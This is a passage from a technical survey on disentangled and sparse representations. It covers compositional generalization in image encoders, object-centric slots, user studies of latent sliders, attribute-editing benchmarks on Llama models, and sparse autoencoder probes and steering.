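The word "requires" in the title depends on a strict condition, stability. A model that named every combination correctly would still violate it if its confidence changed slightly after each retraining, and the theorem would then no longer determine its representation. The theorem also assumes that the encoder is fixed and only the readouts are retrained, whereas in practice the encoder learns from one particular collection of images.

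### How closely existing encoders fit

Uselis and colleagues measured both properties in many versions of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from images and text. They scored linear factoring with a stricter R² than the 2025 study used. They kept only the directions that the readouts use, and rescaled them so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score.

On dSprites, MPI3D and the rendered animals, the encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so sums of factor vectors account for roughly half of the relevant variation. The directions of different factors were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 (0 is exactly perpendicular), compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder.

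They then trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three data sets, encoders with a higher R² were more accurate, and an untrained CLIP network scored lowest on both measures. The relation held as the share of combinations used for training varied from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also held when they replaced the trained readouts with classifiers built from text such as "a photo of a cat".

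The theory predicts this correlation, but the encoders differ in size, training data and method, any of which could improve both R² and accuracy. The two measurements are also not fully independent, because the readouts tested for accuracy determine which directions count towards R².

Similar evidence comes from language. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained small models on SCAN, a benchmark for new combinations of familiar commands. The models failed on examples whose concept vectors overlapped strongly, as expected if directions far from perpendicular interfere with one another.

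### What survives a rotation

Rotating a sum of factor vectors gives the sum of the rotated vectors, so rotation preserves linear factoring. It also preserves angles, so perpendicular changes stay perpendicular. A code can therefore have both properties without lining up with the axes.

In the table of colours and shapes, for example, the code's colour changes are multiples of (3, 1) and its shape changes are multiples of (1, −3), which are perpendicular. But each of the code's two numbers takes a different value for each of the nine kinds of object, so either number alone reveals both colour and shape. The two numbers therefore give equal information about each factor, so the gap between them is zero for both factors and MIG is 0.

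Rotating the code by about 18 degrees puts colour in one number and shape in the other. The first number is then about 6.0 for every red object, 2.8 for every green one and −0.3 for every blue one, whatever their shapes, and MIG rises to 1. Calculating the red triangle from three other objects works equally well before and after the rotation. The colour and shape readouts also make the same predictions before and after, because ordinary gradient descent is rotation-invariant.

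The property that helps with new combinations here is therefore weaker than the one MIG measures. Training for alignment is one way to get linear factoring with perpendicular directions, but a model can have that structure and still score zero on MIG.

This could also explain why alignment scores do predict success in some studies. According to Uselis and colleagues, Abbasi, Rohban and Baghshah found in 2024 that CLIP models with more disentangled codes, by measures such as DCI, were more accurate on unusual pairings of adjectives and nouns. If those codes were also closer to sums of perpendicular parts, their alignment with the axes may not have contributed to the accuracy. Rotating each model's codes and retraining the readouts would show whether it did. Only a sparse readout could be expected to do better on the original codes than on the rotated ones.

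### Scenes with more than one object

An additive code can lose information once a picture contains two objects. In the table's code, a red square and a blue circle add up to (4, 7) + (−1, 2) = (3, 9). A red circle and a blue square also add up to (5, 4) + (−2, 5) = (3, 9). A purely additive code of the scene records that red, blue, a square and a circle are present, but not which colour goes with which shape. Keeping track of these pairings is called binding.

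Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's code for a two-object scene is close to the sum of two object codes. Such sums explained up to 92% of the variance for text and 84% for images. Each object code contains more than the sum of its colour and shape, so a readout trained on CLIP's image codes can recover which objects are present. But this extra part follows no simple rule, and networks trained to predict it failed on unseen objects. This may be why CLIP often cannot match a caption to the right arrangement of colours and shapes.

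Models can succeed on new objects if they train on enough of the possible ones. The same researchers trained pairs of Transformers from scratch on symbolic descriptions of scenes and tested them on scenes in which every object was new. With 400 possible objects, the models had to train on about half of them before they bound reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%.

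The codes of the successful models fitted a formula that adds together the factor vectors and their products. The products distinguish a scene with a red square and a blue circle from one with a red circle and a blue square. Multiplying colour and shape vectors number by number gives (0, 10) for the red square and (−2, 0) for the blue circle, which add up to (−2, 10). For the red circle and the blue square, the total is (4, 4). Across about 500 trained models, those whose codes fitted the formula better were also more accurate on new objects.

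Rotating a code generally changes the form of an elementwise product, but not of a sum. If the axes matter for new combinations, binding may be a better place to look for their effect than naming single objects.

### One vector per object

A more direct solution is an object-centric representation, which gives each object its own vector, called a slot. Each object's colour and shape are then stored together, separately from those of other objects. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared such representations with the ordinary "dense" ones of DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which have one vector per image patch. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors. Its object-centric counterpart, DINOSAURv2, compresses these into seven slots, enough for six objects and the background.

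The task was to answer questions about rendered scenes with three to six objects. In CLEVRTex, one of the three artificial worlds, each object has one of 192 combinations of shape, size and material. Kapl and colleagues withheld 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard), always with 40,000 images. A downstream Transformer with two or five layers took the learned image code and the question as input. An "oracle" version received the true properties of every object instead of the learned code.

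The table gives the percentage of correct answers about scenes made of withheld objects in CLEVRTex.

| Image code | Layers | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (dense) | 2 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| DINOSAURv2 (slots) | 2 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| True properties | 2 | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 |
| DINOv2 (dense) | 5 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOSAURv2 (slots) | 5 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
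| True properties | 5 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

A model that saw only the question got about 42% right. Slots were clearly better at every level with the small downstream model. With the larger one, the dense code did better on the easy split, and slots no longer had an advantage on the hard one. The other two worlds showed a similar but weaker pattern. On their hard splits with five layers, slots led by 0.4 points on Super-CLEVR, a world of vehicles, and tied on MOVi-C, a world of household objects.

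Slots also helped when images were scarce. Kapl and colleagues trained on subsets of 1,024 or more images from the easy split of MOVi-C. With two layers, the slot code did better than the dense code at every size. With five layers, the dense code caught up only when all 40,000 images were used. Variety again mattered more than quantity. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the easy split as with 40,000 from the medium split.

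The small size of the slot code does not explain its lead. When Kapl and colleagues let the two-layer model compress DINOv2's 256 vectors to seven with a trainable layer, accuracy on CLEVRTex fell by 1.2 to 4.8 points, whereas slots raised it by 5.6 to 12.3. Familiarity with the images is harder to rule out as a partial explanation, because the researchers trained the slot models on images from each artificial world but used DINOv2 without further training.

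The advantage comes from grouping information by object into separate slots, which does not require axis alignment. Colour and shape may be thoroughly mixed within a slot, and the downstream model begins with a trainable linear layer that could undo any rotation of the slot's numbers.

The oracle's results are an upper limit on what any code could have achieved in this test. With five layers, it answered 99.6% of questions correctly on familiar combinations in the hard split of CLEVRTex but only 76.2% on new ones. On the hard splits of Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, it reached 67.0% and 78.8% on new combinations. Its input was complete, correct and separated by object and by property, so its errors must come from the downstream model, which had learned from too few combinations. DINOv2 models with 10 or 15 layers did no better on new combinations than those with five.

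## Whether people can read and edit separated factors

The experiments so far tested what networks can do with a code. The interpretability claim is about people, but far fewer researchers have tested it with them, and most papers offer pictures instead.

### Pictures of one number at a time

To make a traversal, researchers encode an image, change one number in its code in equal steps, decode each version and show the results in a row. If a heart grows across the row but stays in place, they conclude that the number encodes size. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), many works judge disentanglement this way. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) notes that numerical disentanglement scores do not consistently agree with what people see in the pictures.

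Traversals can reveal flaws in a representation that a disentanglement score misses. In *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), models trained on images of simple shapes had almost perfect BetaVAE scores, but their traversals showed that they had generally learned only two of the five factors well, and may have mixed even those two.

These rows of images are much weaker evidence that a code is good. Researchers choose the model, the starting image and which numbers to show. A number that enlarges a heart may do something else to a square, and a single row cannot show this. No one checks whether a reader who has seen the row can predict what the number will do to a new image, although interpretability in the sense used here depends on that prediction.

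### Rebuilding an image with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked people to use the codes. Participants saw two images that a decoder had generated from different codes, and had one slider for each number in the first code. Moving a slider immediately redrew the first image. Participants tried to make it match the second, while the screen showed the current agreement as a percentage. On the data sets with known factors, 90% agreement counted as a solution, and participants could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

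One of these data sets was dSprites. The other, Sinelines, contains curves that are each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave, so the factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. Ross and colleagues compared three models with five-number codes: a "ground-truth" model whose sliders were the factors themselves, a VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs without a VAE's noise or KL penalty. For each data set, they recruited fifteen people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person answered five questions per model and afterwards rated each model's difficulty from 1 to 7.

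| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

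MIG and DCI both rank the models in the same order as the participants' success. That is encouraging, but three models per data set make this a weak test, and the differences in score do not match the size of the differences in success. On dSprites, the VAE's MIG was barely above the autoencoder's, yet people solved more than three times as many questions with the VAE. The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but participants found one almost as hard as the autoencoder and the other about as easy as the true factors.

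Three graduate students who thought aloud while they worked gave a likely reason. The Sinelines VAE mixed only the factors of the wave. It had one slider for slope and one for height, which a student soon identified. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders were "moving the object in the diagonal way", so they mixed horizontal and vertical position, much as the rotated code mixes colour and size. The student found this confusing and resorted to trial and error. An average over all the numbers in a code does not show which factors are mixed, and some mixtures give people more trouble than others.

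The study does not isolate the effect of the choice of axes, because an autoencoder also differs from the true factors in other ways. Ross and colleagues considered the possibility that a model that can draw fewer images gives people fewer to search through, so they might find the answer more easily by luck. The dSprites results fit this idea, since the autoencoder reproduced unseen images most accurately and the ground-truth model least accurately. The Sinelines results do not, because the ground-truth model there reproduces every curve exactly and people still did best with it. Giving one group sliders for the true factors and another group sliders for a rotated copy would isolate the effect of the axes, but no participants received a rotated copy.

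Participants could also succeed without understanding the sliders. Those who could make no sense of them tended to move each one until the percentage stopped rising, while those who understood them knew which one to move and in which direction.

### The same models seen through pictures

Sixty other workers tested the usual evidence by looking at an image and judging whether one hidden number in its code was low, medium or high. Half had traversals of that number to help them, and half had example images from each of the three ranges.

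This task did not reliably distinguish the models. On Sinelines, people with example images were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. On dSprites the order was reversed, with 61% for the autoencoder and 75% for the true factors. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a strict threshold for significance, and none of the differences met it.

Some of the errors came from the pictures themselves. A rotation close to zero looks the same as one close to a full turn, so people confused "low" with "high" even though the slider controlled only rotation. The autoencoder's extreme images, by contrast, were sometimes so alike that anyone could match them. With traversals, people did badly on horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images, and almost perfectly on vertical position. The students who thought aloud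 said they matched pictures by eye without trying to work out what the number meant. The pictures can therefore make an uninterpretable code look interpretable, or an interpretable code look uninterpretable.

### Digits, names and longer codes

Ross and colleagues then used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with no known list of factors, and lowered the required agreement to 75%. Each of 105 workers answered seven questions about one model. When the models used five-number codes, workers solved 38% of the questions for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE, 51% for InfoGAN (which trains an image generator against a rival network and encourages separate factors) and 62% for β-TCVAE. They solved 73% for a β-TCVAE trained with digit labels, which let them pick the digit from a list.

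The last figure is the highest, but that model was trained on labels, so β-TCVAE, which was trained without them, is the better test of separation. It beat the autoencoder by 24 points, but this result is only suggestive because each model was tested with just 15 people, whose success rates varied by about 25 points around the average. The ordinary VAE, which many researchers consider easier to interpret than an autoencoder, had no real advantage over it.

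Ten students also wrote names beside the sliders. On average, only a fifth of them could name any of the autoencoder's sliders, while all of them named at least one slider in each β-TCVAE. They agreed most on names for the model trained on labels. Four of the five students who used its five-slider version called the digit selector "number", "digit" or "class", and several described another slider as a rotation or skew.

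When the code grew from five numbers to ten, the typical participant solved one question instead of three with the autoencoder, and six instead of five with the labelled β-TCVAE. The autoencoder's true result was probably worse, because Ross and colleagues kept only people who had solved at least one of the seven questions. Only 42% of those who tried the ten-number autoencoder did so, against 88% for the labelled model.

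In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) studied the effect of the number of sliders more closely. They gave 138 people the same kind of task with one to ten sliders, using faces from the image generator StyleGAN2. The sliders followed the directions of greatest variation in the generator's internal code, and the researchers left out the percentage so that nobody could steer by it. Each additional slider raised the number of slider movements by about 19% and lowered by about a third the odds of a better rating for how understandable the individual sliders were. They recommend showing at most three to five sliders at a time.

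Part of that added difficulty follows from the task design, because the target differed from the starting face along every available slider, so more sliders also meant more to correct. All participants used the same model, so the study cannot show whether better separation would have reduced the difficulty.

Dang and colleagues also tested traversals by adding a strip of five preview images to each slider in half of the tasks. The previews led to fewer movements and more deliberate choices, but they found no evidence that people worked faster or more accurately with them. Previews alone did not always make clear what a slider did.

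People can also do some of the separating themselves. *GANravel* (2023) describes a tool that lets users disentangle editing directions in an image generator. Participants in its user study did so in every assigned task, judging by example images, and in a second study they used the tool to make dog memes.

### Separate but scrambled

In all these studies, sliders that controlled a single factor also moved it in a sensible order. Marconato, Passerini and Teso point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) that disentanglement does not guarantee such an order.

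They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept the person understands, and a display of the machine's code. The person turns the knob for size, finds the number that responds and names it "size". The name is useful only if two conditions hold. Each number must respond to only one knob, which they prove is equivalent to disentanglement. The number must also steadily rise or steadily fall as the knob turns. They call a code that meets both conditions aligned with the person's concepts, a stricter property than alignment with the axes.

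Take the six sizes in dSprites and two codes that each devote one number to size and another to colour.

| True size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size number, ordered code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Size number, scrambled code | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The scrambled number depends only on size and determines it completely, so if the factors are independent, the scrambled code has a MIG of 1, a FactorVAE score of 1 and, with decision trees as the probe, a DCI disentanglement of 1. But a person who moves the slider from 1 to 6 sees objects of size 2, 6, 4, 1, 5 and 3, and can't predict the next size without memorising the table. SAP detects the problem, because a straight line through the scrambled values explains less than 0.1% of the variance in size. MCC also detects it, because the correlation between the number and the true size is only 0.03 in absolute value.

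Scrambling also harms a simple learner. Suppose the task is to pick out the three largest sizes. In the ordered code, one threshold between 3 and 4 is enough. In the scrambled code, a decision tree needs four thresholds, and a classifier with only one gets at most four of the six sizes right. In this example, ordering the values helps both the person and the learner, but most disentanglement scores ignore order.

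A VAE is unlikely to scramble a numerical factor so thoroughly. Its noise blurs neighbouring code values together, so giving sizes 2 and 6 neighbouring codes would spoil the reconstructions. The objection is stronger for codes without such noise, and for factors such as shape that have no natural order. Marconato and colleagues also mention a code that gives several factor values the same number, which makes those values impossible to tell apart.

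Marconato and colleagues' theory is more permissive about related factors. It holds that a person can cope with a mixture inside a block of compatible concepts, such as the two coordinates of a position, so it accepts a rotation of those coordinates. A block that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be much harder to follow. The student's difficulty with diagonal sliders suggests that even compatible mixtures can be hard to use, although those sliders also moved the object in a nonlinear way. Marconato and colleagues accept that which mixtures people can follow is a psychological question that needs user studies.

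A number named after one factor may also hold information about others, which Marconato and colleagues call concept leakage. In one of their examples, an encoder learns shape and size from labelled dSprites images whose objects all sit in the centre. The researchers then freeze the encoder and show it objects near the top right or bottom left corner. A classifier that sees only the "shape" and "size" numbers can guess the corner better than chance, so these numbers carry some information about position. Marconato and colleagues prove that a code cannot leak if it meets their conditions. But a code may meet them on its training images and violate them elsewhere, just as Montero and colleagues' encoders misplaced unseen combinations.

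### Factors that people have no words for

Outside the artificial image sets, the true causes of the data may mean nothing to the person reading the representation. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a ripe apple, where the real factors are the biological processes that make it look ripe, but most people understand "redness", which causes nothing. Likewise, a colour-blind person cannot tell apart some wavelengths of light that affect the image.

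Whitney expected disentangled and interpretable codes to coincide only where the data resemble human experience, as in vision and hearing. He invented a data set of videos in which each pixel's hue changes between frames in proportion to the length of the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled code would store exactly that rule, but most people would find a table of English names and their hue changes easier to read.

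People can sometimes predict what a slider will do, and so edit with it, even when they find it hard to describe to anyone else. One of the students in Ross and colleagues' study could "understand physically" what some β-TCVAE sliders were doing to the digits, but added that "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

### Clean edits in a language model

An edit is clean if it changes only the attribute that the person wants to change. Raising the first number of the rotated code also makes the object grow, so it is not a clean edit of colour. Language models are harder to edit cleanly, because nobody trained them to keep attributes apart. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of editing a model so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

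*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) is a benchmark for such edits. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. For cities these are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The tested model, Llama2-7B, represents each piece of text at each layer as 4,096 numbers, called activations. The edit copies part of these activations from one prompt to another. For instance, the researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", replace the part that supposedly holds the continent with the same part from "Tokyo is a large city", and let the model finish the sentence.

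The cause score is the percentage of such edits after which the model gives the new value, here "Asia". The isolation score is how often the model keeps its old answer when the same edit is made in prompts about each of the other attributes, such as "People in Paris speak". The final score is the average of the two. An edit that did nothing would have a cause score near 0% and an isolation score near 100%, and an edit that perfectly swapped every attribute would have the reverse. Both would average about 50%, so only scores well above that are evidence of a clean edit.

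The methods differ in how they choose the part to copy. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation. A sparse autoencoder represents the activations with a few active features out of many. People also use these features to steer models. Both methods build their features without labels, and a classifier then selects the relevant ones. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which individual neurons to copy from examples of successful edits. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from the same kind of examples but can choose any directions, not only those that line up with neurons. Huang and colleagues added a version called multi-task DAS (MDAS), which is also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged.

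The table gives the percentages for cities not used in training, and the final score averaged over all five kinds of entity.

| Method | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Final score, cities | Final score, all entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| DBM | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
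| MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |

Across all entities, PCA and the sparse autoencoder did no better than an edit that changes nothing. MDAS ranked first, but mainly because of its isolation score, and more than 40% of its city edits failed to change the target.

DBM and DAS both learned from examples of successful edits, but DBM was restricted to the model's own axes and did worse. When Huang and colleagues also trained DBM for isolation, it reached 53.7%, against 60.1% for MDAS. Fairly clean editing therefore does not require single neurons to stand for single attributes, as long as someone knows the right directions. Finding those directions took many labelled examples of each attribute, chosen in advance, so this kind of editing does not depend on people being able to read the code.

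### Attributes that depend on each other

With DAS, an edit to any attribute of a city also tended to change its continent and time zone. A continent edit changed the time zone 62% of the time. This is partly because most time zones in the data begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so an edit that turns "Europe" into "Asia" in one answer will probably do so in the other.

MDAS largely separated these two attributes from the rest, but its cause score for continent on new cities was 69%, compared with 86% for DAS. MDAS did not separate country from language or latitude from longitude well, and these pairs were hard for all five of the methods that learned from labels. When the test used familiar cities in newly worded prompts, only 20% of MDAS's language edits succeeded.

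Country and language are linked, and a model that has learned the link may store them together. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also fails to separate latitude and longitude, which are only weakly related. It may not separate those two because both are numbers.

It is also unclear what else should change when someone edits one of several linked attributes. Moving a city to Japan should also move it to Asia, but RAVEL counts the change of continent as a failure of isolation. Marconato and colleagues argue the opposite with the example of heated metal, whose colour depends on its temperature. A person who raises the temperature in the code expects the colour to change too, and would not accept the name "temperature" for a number that left the colour unchanged. An edit should leave everything else alone when the factors can vary freely, as the colour and size of a drawn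 object can, but when they are linked, somebody has to decide which consequences belong to the edit.

The difficulty remains in newer models. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still used MDAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, with five training pairs about language for every pair about another attribute. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports results for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B on the continent, country and language of cities, including published baselines from the benchmark *MIB* (2025). Half of the test prompts were about the edited attribute and half about another. At its best layer, DAS scored 83–85% on continent, 64–67% on country and 70% on language. Copying a random set of directions scored 62%, 51% and 55–57%, mostly because it left the answers about other attributes unchanged.

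All of these edits copy a value from another prompt, whereas a person using a slider wants to set a value directly. Muratore and Mathis tested this on a simpler attribute, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They trained a small controller to turn a requested position into an edit, using directions they had found in several ways. Gemma-2 2B gave the requested answer 82% of the time with DAS directions, 84% with PCA directions, and 95% when they trained the directions and the controller together. The joint training made the directions about two percentage points worse at carrying the attribute from one prompt to another, so the best directions for copying an attribute differ slightly from the best ones for setting it.

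## Sparse features in language models

Sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they learn features without labels, unlike the editing methods that did best in the RAVEL tests. Nobody has a list of the factors that a language model represents, so researchers use the autoencoder to find candidate features and then check whether each one has a describable meaning. These features now fill the role of the separate numbers in a disentangled code, and people hope that they too will make models more sample-efficient and more interpretable.

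### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

At any layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of up to several thousand activations, *x*. The autoencoder turns this list into a much longer one, *z*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two steps as

*z* = σ(*xW*<sub>enc</sub> + *b*<sub>enc</sub>) and *x̂* = *zW*<sub>dec</sub> + *b*<sub>dec</sub>,

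where σ sets weak values to zero. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖<sub>0</sub>, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of entries in *z* that are not zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature. Its row in *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction in the space of activations, so the reconstruction is a constant plus the directions of the few active features, each multiplied by its strength.

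The penalty is essential because *z* is so long. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without it, the autoencoder could copy each original number into its own feature and leave the other features at zero. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the features would reveal nothing new. Allowing only a few dozen features to be active at once prevents this copying.

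The penalty also affects which directions the features take. A red object of middling size has the rotated code (0.71, 0.71). Two features that each copied one of these numbers would both be active, while a single "red" feature with the direction (1, 1)/√2 could represent the object alone. An object that is both red and large has the rotated code (1.41, 0), which needs only one of the copying features but both a "red" and a "large" feature. Sparsity therefore favours the colour and size directions only if most objects are unusual in one respect at a time. That is a reasonable guess about language, since a sentence touches on very few of the subjects a model knows about, but it is an assumption about the data, like those the impossibility theorem requires.

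The resulting code differs from the disentangled codes in the image experiments. It has more features than the original representation has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Its features also usually represent concepts as present or absent, so colour might be split into separate features for red, green and blue, which makes the code less compact.

Researchers looked for sparse features because the model's own neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) argued that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature with one meaning is monosemantic. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) scored how distinct a unit's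 activation levels are for different concepts, and according to Jørgensen and Hansen, sparse features scored better than neurons.

### Probes trained on few labels

According to the theory of sparse learners, finding the one relevant feature among a million could take as few as 20 yes-or-no labels, whereas a probe on all the raw activations may need thousands. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large-scale test of this prediction in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

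Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each text, they took the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token and trained probes to predict the answer. For the sparse probes, they ran the activations through an autoencoder with 16,000, 131,000 or a million features, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those. The baselines, trained on the raw activations, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

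The tasks were designed to be hard in ways that should favour a sparse learner on well-chosen axes. The number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024, the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50%.

To compare methods, they used what they call a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the standard method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. (The AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is chance.) They then added the sparse probes to the list, chose again the same way, and checked whether the test AUC improved. This avoids the common mistake of training probes on many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the test data, which will produce a winner by luck alone.

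Average performance did not improve meaningfully in any setting. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With few examples or unbalanced classes, it chose sparse probes for up to 40 tasks.

### What the choice among probes can and cannot detect

The quiver method chooses among probes by their validation scores, so it works only if the validation data resemble the test data. When some of the labels are wrong, the validation labels are wrong too, so Kantamneni and colleagues fixed one sparse probe in advance (16,000 features, 128 of them used) and compared it with logistic regression. They did the same when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. On average, the sparse probe did worse in both cases.

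Validation is also crude at very small sample sizes, where sparse features should save the most data. Two "yes" and two "no" examples form only four pairs, so barring ties the AUC can take just five values, and several methods will often share the top score. Choosing among them could hide a modest advantage for sparse features. The quiver also measures only what a sparse probe adds to an engineer's existing tools. A sparse probe that matched logistic regression everywhere would add nothing by this measure, even though it would be easier to interpret.

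Still, the theory predicted a gap large enough to detect, so one of its premises probably fails. The sparsity assumption may be wrong. Probes did better when they used more features and when the autoencoder allowed more active features per token, which suggests that a concept like "front-page headline" is spread over many features. The autoencoder also loses information when it rewrites the activations. And the unfavorable bounds for rotation-invariant learners assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, which activations do not. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even the model's true features might help a probe only mildly, and suggest testing this on small models whose features are known.

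An earlier advantage for sparse probes also shrank against stronger baselines. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse probes using each feature's highest value across a text's tokens slightly outperformed raw-activation probes on a single dataset. In a similar set-up on 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that such pooled sparse probes beat last-token raw-activation probes 19.6% of the time, against 2.2% for last-token sparse probes. But when the raw-activation probes could also learn how to weight tokens, the sparse probes won only 8.7% of the time.

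Reading the features did help explain failures. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most to the English version and not at all to the French. The description was accurate for the examples it was based on but misleading beyond them, a weakness it shares with traversals. In another task, telling human from machine-written text, a feature with an AUC of 0.82 turned out to respond mainly to punctuation, because the machine-written samples more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe revealed the same flaw once the researchers looked at which tokens it responded to most strongly.

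### Gains when most labels are wrong

*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports a more favourable result with image encoders. It compares linear probes on three sets of features: the original features of an encoder trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of altered versions of the same image together; the features of a sparse autoencoder; and features from NCL, a variant of contrastive training that keeps the numbers in the code from going negative. The table gives the probes' accuracy as the share of wrong training labels increases.

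| Images | Features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Original | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 54.5% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sparse autoencoder | 54.4% | 51.3% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | NCL | 52.8% | 52.3% | 44.9% |

With clean labels, the monosemantic features perform slightly worse, consistent with Kantamneni and colleagues' results on plentiful data. The advantage of monosemantic features grows with label noise, as expected from the theory of sparse learners.

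The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because "noise" means different things in them. The image sets have 100 classes, so if 90% of labels are wrong and the errors fall evenly, the correct class still gets 10% of the labels and each wrong one about 1%. A probe that averages over many images can still find the correct class. With yes-or-no labels, flipping half of them destroys all the information, so the test cannot go past 50%. The image comparison also uses the same kind of linear probe on different features, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues tuned the penalty of their baseline. A stronger penalty on the original features might close part of the gap in the table, since much of the damage from wrong labels comes from fitting them too closely.

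*Beyond Interpretability* also considers training with few examples, but it does so by fine-tuning pretrained networks, including language models on small labelled datasets. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, whereas training a probe does not. A benefit from keeping features monosemantic during fine-tuning would be useful, but it would concern how networks change in training and would be weak evidence of how many examples a learner needs on a frozen code.

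### Steering with sparse features

An engineer can steer a model with a feature by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, or by fixing the feature's strength at a high value. Turning up a "baseball" feature should bring baseball into the answer. In the benchmark AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model gives each steered answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the grades, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. In the original benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and telling the model in the prompt to mention the concept worked best.

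Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable autoencoders steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They ranked the autoencoders by interpretability and by steering performance, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 (they disagree on every pair) to 1 (they agree on every pair). The result was 0.30, so of two autoencoders picked at random, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time.

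Sparsity seems to account for part of this weak link. When autoencoders were grouped by sparsity, τ was 0.54 among those with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520. The average across all the groups, 0.17, was not clearly different from zero. Each group contained only 15 autoencoders, so the figures for single groups are rough.

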